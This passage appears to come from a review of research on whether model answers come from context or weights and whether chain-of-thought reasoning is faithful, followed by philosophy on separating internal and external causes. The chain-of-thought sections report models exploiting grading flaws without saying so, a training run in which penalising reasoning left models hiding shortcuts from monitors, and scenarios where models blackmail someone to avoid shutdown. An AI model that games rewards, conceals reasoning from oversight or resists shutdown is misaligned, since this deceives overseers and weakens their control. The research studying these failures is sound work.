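Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied how this affects ContextCite and three similar methods. They controlled what was in the weights by training three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, and compared each model before and after. The passages that a method ranked highest often changed after training, although the questions and contexts were the same. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

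When an answer comes from training, a near-zero score for a passage that supports it is correct if the score is meant to show which sentences the answer depends on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed their method for that purpose and intended it to credit no sentences in this case. Trinh and colleagues regard the result as a failure because an irrelevant passage can get the same score. The score does mislead readers who take it to mean that the passage is irrelevant and discard evidence they need to check the answer.

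Separate measures can avoid this confusion. Trinh and colleagues compare a model's accuracy with no context, the full context, only the top-ranked passages, and everything except those passages:

sufficiency = (A_top − A_none) / (A_full − A_none)

necessity = (A_full − A_rest) / (A_full − A_none)

In one case, the three passages ranked highest by a method called TracLLM had a sufficiency of 1.00 but a necessity of 0.44. Those three alone recovered the full benefit of the context, but the other passages could partly replace them.

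When a model has already learned all the answers, its accuracy is the same with and without the context, so both formulas divide by zero. Trinh and colleagues therefore apply them to the model as it was before the extra training. This shows which passages could have supplied the answer, but not which source the trained model used.

They also adapted the four methods to label each passage as already in the model's weights or new. Accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. But the correct label depended on whether the passage was in the training texts, and a model can use a passage in its prompt even if it was trained on that passage. The result shows that the scores do not reveal whether the model was trained on a passage, which is a different question from where the answer came from.

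Another option is to change "Paris" to "Rome" in the prompt, so that the prompt conflicts with the weights. If the model then answers "Rome", it took that answer from the prompt. It may still have relied on its weights when the two agreed, because a conflict can itself change how the model processes the text. Minder and colleagues' direction doesn't help either, since the model should answer "Paris" at both settings.

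Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify the source of an answer from the model's activations. Instead of using conflicts between the prompt and the weights, they used cases where only one source was available, removing the answer from the passage for facts the model knew and leaving it in for facts it did not know. The probes identified the source with scores of up to 0.96 out of 1, while classifiers given only the text scored about 0.66.

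When the prompt and the trained weights both supplied the same answer, a probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt. This is the most direct evidence so far on such cases, but nobody knows which source the model used for these answers. The probe may also respond partly to the answer's presence in the text. Its score fell to 0.724 when the researchers placed the correct answer in an unrelated passage. Jin and Harrasse also warn that a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

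A stronger test would separately block the model's attention to the passage and disrupt its recall of the stored fact, then do both at once. If the answer survived each intervention alone but not both together, either source would have been enough to produce it. This result still would not show how much of the answer to credit to each source.

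## Does written reasoning cause the answer, and does testing it change that?

A model's written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is part of its context by the time it answers, so it can affect the answer just as a document in the prompt can. It may also have no effect if the model would have given the same answer without it. A line such as "23 + 17 = 40" looks like a step toward the answer in either case.

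Researchers usually test written reasoning in one of two ways. They plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions using it, which can show that the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. Or they alter a step in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes with it, which tests whether the reasoning itself influenced the answer.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards one of the options. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, although some switches happen by chance. The researcher then checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

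Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. One of their hints was to make "(A)" the correct option in all of the prompt's worked examples. Models often followed such hints and, according to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), rationalised their answers without acknowledging the hints' influence.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across six kinds of hint, the rate at which the models admitted using the hint was often below 20%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) adds that rewarding the models for correct answers made their reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned to exploit flaws in their grading didn't mention doing so, even though nobody had trained them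 to hide it from a monitor. Anthropic's researchers concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

A model that doesn't mention a hint in its written reasoning may still have used that reasoning to reach its answer. Suppose the hint is that a professor favours option C. The model might write an argument for C that omits the professor, then choose C because of that argument. Mentioning the hint is also weaker evidence than it looks that the reasoning caused the answer, because the hint may separately cause the model to mention it and to use it, as in the causal bypasses described earlier.

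### Altering the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave eight multiple-choice tests to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 samples of its reasoning for each question. They then altered the reasoning directly by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots.

One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model continued from the mistake and reached 6%, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

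The table shows how much the answers depended on the reasoning in four of the tests. A score of zero means the answer never changed, no matter where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| | Reasoning cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **AQuA (algebra)** | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| **LogiQA (logic)** | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 point |
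| **HellaSwag (text completion)** | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 points |
| **ARC Easy (school science)** | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

Reasoning changed the model's answers on more than 60% of the algebra questions but on fewer than 10% of the questions in each of three science tests. It also affected many answers on the logic test while hardly improving accuracy, so a model can rely on its reasoning without becoming more accurate.

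Replacing the reasoning with dots gave the model as much text to process but did not improve its accuracy. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference. The benefit therefore seems to come from the reasoning's meaning rather than from extra computing time or information hidden in its wording. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning, possibly because they could answer more of the questions without it.

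In the mistake test, the answer may change for reasons other than the mistake. After inserting the mistake, Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite the rest of the reasoning with some randomness in word choice, which can change an answer on its own. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of reasoning is never enough for this kind of study. They generate many continuations with and without a given sentence and compare the results. In scenarios where models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being shut down, they found that sentences about self-preservation had unusually little effect on what followed, which suggests that the stated motive was not the main cause.

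### When a model needs its reasoning

Later studies suggest that models depend on written reasoning more for some tasks than for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues, who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

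A model may even settle on an answer before it writes anything. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on activations at the last token before the reasoning and could often predict the final answer. But a probe can predict correctly when the model only leans towards an answer that the reasoning could still change.

Other researchers have tried removing knowledge from the weights instead of words from the text. One method described in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* makes a model unlearn the information in a reasoning step, then checks whether its answer changes. Only some steps affect the answer. The paper also describes evidence that models depend more on their reasoning when the computation is harder and when they have been trained to reason, but not simply because they are larger. Lanham and colleagues' finding about larger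 models may therefore not apply to models trained to reason.

### Altering one number in a sum

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, wanted a task that a model might be able to do without its reasoning, but might not. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. The model usually splits up the second number and adds one part at a time. For 111 + 435, it writes:

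111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546.

The researchers made 256 chains of reasoning in this format, each with different numbers. They altered one number at a time and checked what the model wrote at the point that should depend on that number. For example, they changed the second 511 to 611, so the next calculation began "611 + 30 =". A model that adds the numbers it has written should continue with 641. If it continues with 541, it must be using something else.

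Across the steps the researchers tested, the model followed the alteration 39.3% of the time on average. At one step, the model only had to copy the finished sum after "So the sum is". When the researchers altered that sum, the model copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

Kang and colleagues conclude that, at least half the time, the model had already determined its answer independently of the reasoning. The result doesn't quite show this, because the question and the earlier steps were still in the context and the model could have worked out the correct sum at the end.

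Following the reasoning is also often a matter of degree. The model frequently gave both the altered answer and the original one substantial probability at the same step, so it was probably computing both.

### What the model writes after an error

In a second experiment, the researchers inserted an error and let the model write the rest of its reasoning. They labelled 60 continuations by hand and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label all 3,072.

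| | Labelled by hand | Labelled by Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Points out the error and corrects it** | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| **Carries the error through to a wrong answer** | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| **Adds a step that cancels the error** | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| **Reasons with the error but gives the right answer** | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The 60 hand-labelled continuations came from only five sums, so those percentages are less certain than the number of samples suggests.

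Kang and colleagues regard the last two patterns as signs that the model is justifying an answer it already has. In one case, an error changed 252 + 175 to 252 + 500. The model then added "− 325" and reached 427, the correct sum. It could have produced this contrived-looking step without already having the sum, by subtracting the 175 in the question from 500.

Open corrections are also ambiguous, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The model may have checked the faulty step, or it may have found that the step didn't lead to an answer it already had.

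The corrections are a problem for Lanham and colleagues' mistake test, which counts an unchanged answer as a sign that the model ignored its reasoning. A model that finds and corrects a mistake has clearly used the text. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes everything after the altered step, so the model can't correct the error in writing, though it could still correct it internally.

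### Layers 5 to 19 and frozen attention

Because the model so often detected the errors, Kang and colleagues suspected that altering a step changed how the model used its reasoning. They tested this mainly on the second addition (511 + 30 in the example), where the model followed an altered number only 21.1% of the time.

They first used activation patching, leaving the text unchanged and replacing the number's activations at a single layer with activations from a different sum. When the patched layer was between 5 and 19, the model mostly gave the answer that fitted the new number. At earlier or later layers, it mostly gave the original answer.

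They suggest that the early layers check the number against the rest of the text and mark it if something is wrong. A number inserted after this check has no such mark, so the model uses it. A number inserted in the last layers comes too late to affect the answer. Replacing the activations at every layer up to a given point produced a similar pattern, which suggests that the mark is in the number's own activations, where the replacement would erase it.

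The other experiment concerned attention patterns, which determine how much the model uses each earlier position in the text. The researchers recorded these patterns on 20 other sums, with and without an altered number. They then altered a number in each of the original 256 sums and forced the model to use the recorded patterns.

The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time when its attention was frozen to patterns from unaltered sums, and 14.7% of the time when the patterns came from altered sums, so freezing the attention is not enough to make the model follow the number. When its attention is not frozen, the model seems to shift it away from a number that doesn't fit.

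### Did the test change the mechanism?

Kang and colleagues conclude that a model may use a written step in an ordinary run but stop relying on it when a researcher alters it. The test would then underestimate how much the reasoning normally matters. They compare this with earlier work in which researchers disabled one component of a model and others took over the same job. The switch away from a written step differs because it changes whether the written reasoning describes what the model is doing. An intervention can also cause the opposite error by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use, which makes an unimportant component look important.

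The paper's appendix supports a simpler reading. The number 511 appears twice in the example, as the result of one addition and the start of the next. The researchers altered each copy separately and then both together.

| Altered number | Next sum follows the alteration |
| --- | --- |
| **First 511** | 9.4% |
| **Second 511** | 21.1% |
| **Both** | 100% |

The model's final answer to the user showed the same pattern. It never changed when they altered only the last of the two written totals, but changed 99.2% of the time when they altered both.

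The model did not always correct the error. It used the altered number whenever both copies agreed, even though "111 + 400 = 611" is false. It may follow the same procedure in every run, using the written numbers if they agree and drawing on other information if they don't. If so, altering one copy activates a part of the model's usual mechanism that is inactive when the text is consistent, rather than replacing that mechanism.

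On both readings, altering only one copy of a number makes the written reasoning look less important than it is. If the model reacts only to inconsistency, researchers can avoid this by altering every copy, and so measure how much the model normally depends on its reasoning. If it reacts to interference more generally, any alteration might distort the measurement. The results from altering both copies favour the first reading, at least for these sums.

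The layer experiment's result has another possible explanation. The replacement activations came from a sum in which the new number was correct, and they may have contained more than that number. If they already included the result of the next addition, the model could have given the new answer without using the written step. This objection applies less to the attention experiment, which copied only which positions the model attended to, not the numbers at those positions.

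However, freezing attention also stops the model from adjusting to the text, and it worsened performance at some other steps. At the first addition, the model often produced random numbers resembling either the original answer or the altered one. At the step where it copied the finished sum, the model followed the alteration less often with either kind of frozen pattern than with no freezing. The evidence for a change of mechanism is therefore strongest for one step in one kind of sum.

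Kang and colleagues also looked for the mark in the model's activations. They subtracted a vector associated with doubt, which makes models more likely to recheck their reasoning when added. Subtracting it raised the rate at which the model followed the altered number from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between altered and unaltered activations was small and its direction was almost unrelated to the doubt vector's, so the researchers consider the result inconclusive.

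The 39.3% figure should not be taken as typical of written reasoning either. In tests with other prompts, and in tests of a smaller DeepSeek-R1 model, the model followed most alterations either nearly always or hardly ever. The DeepSeek model followed them significantly more often than GPT-OSS-20B did.

Resampling, as in *Thought Branches*, might avoid some of these problems because it uses text the model could have written itself, which is less likely to look like an error. But resampling is hard to apply to easy arithmetic, where a model rarely produces a wrong step for researchers to study.

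### Measuring a bypass

Some researchers leave the text of the reasoning unchanged and measure how much the answer depends on the model's activations for it. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from 2024. The researchers took a prompt that included reasoning and one that left it out, then replaced the activations at the reasoning's positions in the first with activations from the second.

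They measured how far this lowered the log probability of a fixed answer, and called the drop Δcot. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning, which gave a drop of Δctrl. They counted any increase as zero. Their measure of the reasoning's influence is

CMI = max(0, Δcot − Δctrl) / (Δcot + Δctrl)

bypass score = 1 − CMI

CMI stands for "CoT-mediated influence", where CoT means chain of thought. If patching the reasoning lowers the log probability by 3 and patching other positions lowers it by 1, the CMI is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. If both drops are close to zero, the method sets the CMI to zero.

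Four of the eight prompts had a CMI of zero, including both questions about Paris. The highest score, 0.56, came from a logic puzzle about people's ages. In some arithmetic and logic prompts, the CMI reached 1 at particular layers even though the average was low. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models often bypass the written reasoning when they compute their answers.

Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The researchers wrote the reasoning themselves, so the experiment didn't test the model's own reasoning. In one prompt, they argued that Paris sounds like "Paraguay" and so must be in South America. They measured the probability of the answer "Paraguay", and the CMI was zero. If the score worked as intended, something other than that argument must have led the model to treat Paris as the capital of Paraguay, which is implausible.

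The published prompts suggest what went wrong. Each one already ends with the answer, with or without the reasoning, so the score may measure how likely the model is to repeat an answer it has just read. The probabilities support this explanation. In the prompt with correct reasoning about Paris, "France" had a log probability of −12.3, a probability of about one in 200,000, which is far too low for an answer the model was about to give to such an easy question.

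A CMI of zero can also mean that patching other positions did more damage than patching the reasoning, or that neither had a measurable effect. The bypass score is 1 in all these cases, but only some of them suggest that the model ignored its reasoning.

### Penalising what a model writes

Training can change what a model discloses in its reasoning without improving its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

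Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have concluded that the training was working.

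In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty on the text, rather than additional practice, caused the decline in mentions.

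## Why might internal and external factors be impossible to separate?

The experiments so far require a researcher to change an internal factor without changing an external one, or the reverse. The altered sums in the previous section cast some doubt on whether this is possible, because changing one written number seemed to affect how the model used the rest of its reasoning. Some biologists and philosophers, writing about genes, brains and bodies rather than language models, object more broadly that in certain systems nobody can separate internal from external factors.

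The objection that internal and external factors can't be separated often conflates three claims, any of which can be true of a system when the others are not. The first is that the effect of each factor depends on the other, so nobody can say what share of the result each one produced. The second is that each factor keeps changing the other, so nobody can vary one while holding the other constant. The third is that there is no principled way to draw a line between the inside of the system and the outside.

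### Interaction

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the best-known argument about interaction while criticising research on inherited human traits. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), he separates two questions about causes. A doctor may ask which of two alternative causes, such as one rare gene or many common ones, produced a patient's disorder, and this may have an answer. Asking how much of a man's height comes from his genes and how much from his environment is different, because his height depends on both throughout. If two men build a wall by laying bricks side by side, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one of them only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick can't tell us how much of the wall is due to each.

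It can be impossible to say whether a report came from the model's state or from its prompt, because the report may require both. In the hypothetical table below, a model reports an injected thought only if a researcher has injected one and the prompt has explained what injection is.

| | Prompt doesn't explain injection | Prompt explains injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No injection** | 0% | 0% |
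| **Injection** | 0% | 100% |

Removing either the injection or the explanation from the bottom right cell lowers the rate by 100 points, so crediting each with its full effect would count the same 100 points twice. In the bread example in the first section, by contrast, the two effects added up to the total.

The report in this table is still grounded, because it depends on the internal state whenever the prompt explains injection. Because the state and the prompt interact, a researcher can't say how much of the report is due to each, but can still find out whether the report depends on the state.

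Lindsey found a weaker version of this pattern in Claude Opus 4.1. The model succeeded on about 20% of trials when the prompt explained the experiment. Lindsey also repeated the injections, at the best layer and a strength of 2, but asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" In that test, 2 of 50 answers (4%) suggested introspective awareness. Lindsey suggests that the explanation primes the model to detect injections better.

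However, injection also raised the share of "yes" answers to this vaguer question from 20% to 42%. This 22-point rise is about as large as the success rate with the full explanation. Perhaps the model was affected just as often but had less reason to describe the effect as a foreign thought, since nobody had mentioned one. Whether the prompt and the injection interact may therefore depend on which answers the researcher counts, and the samples are small.

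Whether the factors can be separated also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose an injection doubles the rate of some report under every prompt, from 10% to 20% under one and from 20% to 40% under another. The increase in percentage points depends on the prompt, but because the ratio is constant, the effects of the injection and the prompt add on a logarithmic scale. No change of scale can make the effects add in the table above, where the injection has no effect under one of the prompts.

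### Dividing up the variation

Researchers who accept that they can't divide one man's height between genes and environment often divide the differences between people instead. The usual method is the analysis of variance, which Lewontin writes as

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is one person's height and μ is the population average. G is the average for everyone with the same genes, E is the average for everyone in the same environment, GE is whatever remains because of the particular combination of genes and environment, and e is random variation.

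Lewontin objects that the sizes of these terms depend on which genes and environments are common. He imagines two genotypes whose responses to temperature cross, so one does better in the cold and the other in the heat. Over the full range, neither is better on average. But if most of the population lives in the cold, the analysis will show a strong effect of genotype and very little interaction.

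The same thing happens with the invented table. Suppose a researcher injects a thought in half of the trials, choosing those trials independently of the prompt. The columns below show two mixes of prompts.

| Share of the variation in reports | 90% of prompts explain injection | 10% of prompts explain injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **State** | 82% | 5% |
| **Prompt** | 9% | 47% |
| **Interaction** | 9% | 47% |

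The model is the same in both columns. A researcher who took these figures as facts about the model would conclude from one experiment that its reports mostly reflect its internal state, and from the other that they hardly reflect it.

Removing a source of variation can also increase the total variance. If the researcher goes from including an explanation in 10% of prompts to including one in all of them, the prompt no longer varies, but the variance of the reports rises from 0.0475 to 0.25. Lewontin points out the same seemingly absurd result in genetics, where fixing the environment can make a population more varied.

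Lewontin would replace these shares with a norm of reaction, which lists the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. He plots how well fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survive at 16.5, 21 and 25.5°C. Larvae with a few of the chromosomes do badly at every temperature, but most of the plotted lines cross, which means the survival ranking changes with temperature. The equivalent for self-reports is a table of report rates for each combination of internal state and prompt.

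Lewontin prefers the full table because a trait can be completely heritable in a population and still respond to a simple change in the environment, which is why doctors can treat some inherited disorders of metabolism. Similarly, a model's internal states might account for all the variation in its reports under one prompt, yet a new prompt might change every report.

### What Shapley values can do

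Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer a way to divide a result even when its causes interact. They give each factor the average of what it adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. With a state s and a prompt p, the state's share is

φₛ = ½[v(s) − v(none)] + ½[v(s, p) − v(p)]

where v is the report rate with the listed factors present. The shares always add up to the total effect. In the invented table, the injection and the explanation get 50 points each.

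They would also get 50 points each if either one were enough by itself, as when a fact is in both the prompt and the weights. Removing one would then leave the report unchanged, whereas in the table it eliminates the report. Researchers therefore can't use Shapley values to predict what an intervention would do.

The shares also depend on the prompt chosen for comparison. Suppose Opus 4.1 never succeeds without an injection. Comparing Lindsey's full explanation (20%) with the question about "anything unusual" (4%) gives the injection 12 points and the explanation 8. Comparing it instead with the reworded version of the full prompt described earlier (18%) gives the injection 19 points and the wording 1. Shapley values are a reasonable way to share credit once a researcher has chosen a comparison, but readers still need the full table.

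### Feedback

Lewontin also mentions cases where the environment depends partly on the genes. An animal that is sensitive to heat may look for cooler places to live. Employers may refuse to hire people because of their skin colour, and an analysis of variance would then make economic success look heritable.

In a coupled system, internal and external factors constantly influence each other. The philosopher Andy Clark calls this continuous reciprocal causation. When musicians improvise together, for example, each responds to the others while the others respond to them.

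A small pair of equations makes it possible to check what feedback prevents. Let x be the activity of something inside a system and y the activity of something outside it:

x′ = −x + 0.5y + u

y′ = −y + 0.5x + v

Here x′ and y′ are the rates at which x and y change. Each quantity fades if nothing sustains it, rises with the other, and has its own constant input, u or v. When both inputs are 1, x and y both settle at 2.

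To find out how much of x comes from inside, a researcher might clamp y at 0, which means holding it there so that it no longer responds to x. Then x settles at 1, half its earlier value. But y had reached 2 partly because x was raising it, so the clamp removed some of x's influence on itself along with the contribution from outside. The result therefore doesn't show that half of x was internal and half external.

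Changing the inputs instead of the activities avoids this problem. Setting both rates of change to zero and solving gives

x = 1.33u + 0.67v

When both inputs are 1, the inside input u adds 1 to x directly. That raises y by 0.5, which adds another 0.25 to x, and the loop repeats, so u adds 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1.33 in total. The outside input v reaches x only through y, so it adds half as much, 0.67. Neither input's effect depends on the other's value, so feedback alone doesn't prevent us from dividing x between them.

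Nonlinearity can prevent it, even without feedback. Suppose instead that

x′ = −x + uy

y′ = −y + v

Now x has no influence on y, so there is no loop. y settles at v, and x settles at u times v. With both inputs at 1, x is 1, and setting either input to 0 reduces x to 0. As with the bricks and mortar, we can't divide x into a part due to u and a part due to v.

Clamping can mislead even when it leaves the system's state unchanged. If the researcher clamps y at 2 in the original system, the value it would have settled at anyway, x stays at 2. But raising u by 1 now raises x by only 1 instead of 1.33, because the clamp breaks the loop.

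This matters more when the coupling is stronger. If both coupling constants are 0.1 instead of 0.5, x settles at 1.11 in the free system, and clamping y at 0 lowers it to 1. Ignoring the loop would cause an error of about 10%. If the constants are 0.9, x settles at 10 in the free system, and a researcher can learn very little about how the system normally behaves from the clamped value of 1.

Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their main parts are only weakly linked. In a building with well-insulated walls, for example, the air within each room reaches an even temperature long before the rooms reach the same temperature as each other. Over short periods, a researcher can study one room while mostly ignoring the others. Simon's idea resolves the feedback objection for such systems, but researchers have to measure a given system to find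 out whether it is one of them. The idea helps little with the strongly coupled systems that Clark has in mind.

### Two runners on a track

Real feedback loops are often nonlinear, and Madary, in *Showtime at the Cartesian Theater?*, argues that in complex nonlinear systems nobody can assign precise causal roles to the parts. His example comes from the mathematician Steven Strogatz. Two friends, Eric and Harold, run around a circular track. Each has a preferred pace, but they want to run together:

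dθ₁/dt = ω₁ + K₁ sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

dθ₂/dt = ω₂ + K₂ sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are Eric's and Harold's positions on the track, ω₁ and ω₂ are their preferred paces, and K₁ and K₂ measure how strongly each adjusts to the other. Madary asks what explains Eric's pace once they are running together. The best explanation has to include both runners, because Eric's brain is responding to Harold, whose brain is responding to Eric. The common-sense answer, that Eric's brain is moving his muscles, leaves out Harold's influence.

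That much is right, but the example doesn't support the stronger claim that nobody can separate their contributions. Solving the equations for runners who stay together gives

shared pace = (K₂ω₁ + K₁ω₂) / (K₁ + K₂)

Suppose Eric prefers to run 10 laps an hour and Harold 12, and Eric adjusts his pace three times as strongly as Harold does. They will run at 11.5 laps an hour. Each extra lap per hour in Harold's preferred pace adds 0.75 to the shared pace, and each extra lap in Eric's adds 0.25. The two preferences have separate, additive effects even though the equations are nonlinear and the runners influence each other.

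The formula holds only while the runners stay together. If their preferred paces differ by more than K₁ + K₂, they can't keep in step, and one pulls away. Nobody can divide that outcome into a part due to Eric's preference and a part due to Harold's, because it depends on the difference between them. In this example, nonlinearity means we can assign shares only within a range of conditions, much as Lewontin found with genes and environments.

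### The boundary and the imagined duplicate

Both problems rest on the assumption that we know which factors are internal. The philosopher Susan Hurley questioned that assumption, starting from a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975.

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth both say "Water is wet." Putnam argued that they mean different things because they are talking about different liquids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* describes the design of this thought experiment as holding fixed what is inside the head, varying the environment, and finding that some mental states vary too.

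Even if a thought's meaning depends on something outside the head, the thought itself can still be inside it. The encyclopedia uses an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A skin condition counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sunburn is still on the skin.

Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, challenges the assumption that one can hold internal factors fixed while changing external ones. Hurley distinguishes the content of a thought, meaning what it is about, from its vehicle, the physical process that explains why someone has that thought on a particular occasion. Both sides of the Twin Earth debate had typically assumed that vehicles are internal. Without that assumption, one couldn't copy everything relevant inside a person and then change only their surroundings.

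Hurley points out that we already accept vehicles of content that are spread across the brain. A relation between activity in two regions can carry content without any single cell monitoring it. If relations inside the skull can carry content, relations that cross the skull might too. When brain, body and environment continually affect one another, she asks, "what in principle stops the spread?" Her paper deliberately leaves the question open and rejects only the quick argument that vehicles must be internal because people can think about absent things. Pen and paper may be part of how someone reasons about a drawn triangle, even if that person can also reason about an imaginary triangle without them.

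Feedback makes an exact internal duplicate hard to arrange. If the environment constantly affects a system's internal state, changing the environment will soon change that state. Putnam's case avoids this only because the two liquids affect people in the same way, and even there the duplicate's body presumably contains a different liquid.

The problem is clearer in a case that Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Otto has poor memory and relies on a notebook, which gives the address of a museum as 53rd Street. Twin Otto is supposedly identical from the skin inwards, but he once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. O'Regan, in a doctoral thesis that discusses Hurley's work, objects that the two men can't be internally identical. Writing a different number takes different hand movements and brain activity, and reading it sends a different pattern of light to the eye. Hurley used the term "general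 duplication assumption" for the belief that such duplicates are always available.

This is a good objection to the thought experiment, but it supports the feedback claim more than the boundary claim. Eric and Harold keep changing each other's pace, so nobody can change how one runs and expect the other to run as before. But they are still two people, and the boundary between them is clear.

### Moving the line

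Hurley's evidence for moving the boundary includes people whose brains lack the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves. Surgeons have cut it in some people to treat epilepsy, and these patients can respond as if they had two streams of awareness when tests send different information to each half. People born without a corpus callosum pass almost all of the tests that the surgical patients fail.

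The two halves of the brain can share information through routes outside it. People can move their eyes or head to show both halves the same thing, and a smile produces sensations that reach both. According to O'Regan, Hurley imagines someone born without a corpus callosum who has always used such routes automatically and effortlessly. That person never had two separate minds that later learned to communicate. Hurley therefore sees no reason to exclude the outside routes from the system that supports a unified consciousness.

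O'Regan accepts the example but draws the weaker conclusion that the outside route helps make unified consciousness possible without being part of it. The example is also hypothetical, and many people born without a corpus callosum probably rely on other connections within the brain.

In *Varieties of Externalism* (2010), Hurley distinguished four kinds of externalism, based on two distinctions. An explanation may concern what a mental state is like or how it comes about on a given occasion, and it may concern what the state is about or how it feels. In a passage that Madary quotes, she saw no reason, apart from explanatory success, to treat factors inside a chosen boundary as more fundamental than those outside it. On this view, the skull has no special status, but the boundary isn't arbitrary, because some boundaries allow better explanations than others.

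### When the brain gets unusual input

Further evidence comes from cases in which a brain area gets input from an unusual source. In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë ask whether the resulting experience fits the area's usual input or its new one. They call the first outcome cortical dominance and the second cortical deference.

Some people who have lost an arm feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing arm. This is called dominance because the experience still fits the arm, even though the brain area that used to serve the arm now receives signals from the face. In deference, the experience fits the new input instead. For example, when people who became blind early in life read Braille, they experience touch, even though reading activates brain areas that normally process vision. Hurley and Noë also see deference in ferrets whose visual signals have been redirected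 to auditory areas, though ferrets can't report whether they are seeing or hearing.

In another case, a camera controls a device that presses patterns onto a person's skin. With practice, people may begin to experience these patterns as something like sight, but only if they control the camera themselves. Hurley and Noë suggest that this shift depends on how the input changes as the person acts. Visual input changes in characteristic ways when people turn or move closer, and the device reproduces those changes on the skin. They expect dominance when a person is passive or when the new input isn't part of a loop between action and input.

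Their hypothesis predicts that if people with a phantom arm stroked their own faces while watching in a mirror, the misplaced feeling would give way to an ordinary sensation of touch on the face.

These cases make it hard to infer an experience from the active brain area alone. They don't show that the same whole brain could have different experiences in different environments, because the rerouting and practice also change the brain. Hurley and Noë say this too. They don't dispute that experience depends on the brain, but argue that looking inside it may be the wrong way to explain why one kind of activity feels like sight and another like touch. Their argument is compatible with drawing the boundary between internal and external factors at the skull.

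### Coupling and constitution

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two philosophers who reject the idea that the mind extends beyond the brain, think that arguments like Hurley's confuse causing something with being part of it. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. Madary describes how they compare perception to the cooling done by an air conditioner. The thermostat, fan and compressor all help cool the air, but the cooling itself happens at the evaporator coil. In the same way, eye movements and objects may help cause perception while perception itself happens in the brain. Adams and Aizawa also discuss two pendulums joined by a spring. Each affects the other's motion, but the second pendulum is not part of the first one's motion.

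Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, tried to answer this objection by simulating two circular robots. Each robot had two motors and two sound sensors, and emitted a constant hum. An evolutionary algorithm kept the robots that were best at finding each other and staying close. The researchers began with three artificial neurons per robot and removed them one at a time. The robots could still do the task with one neuron each.

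The state s of that neuron follows the equation

τs′ = −s + wσ(s + θ) + I

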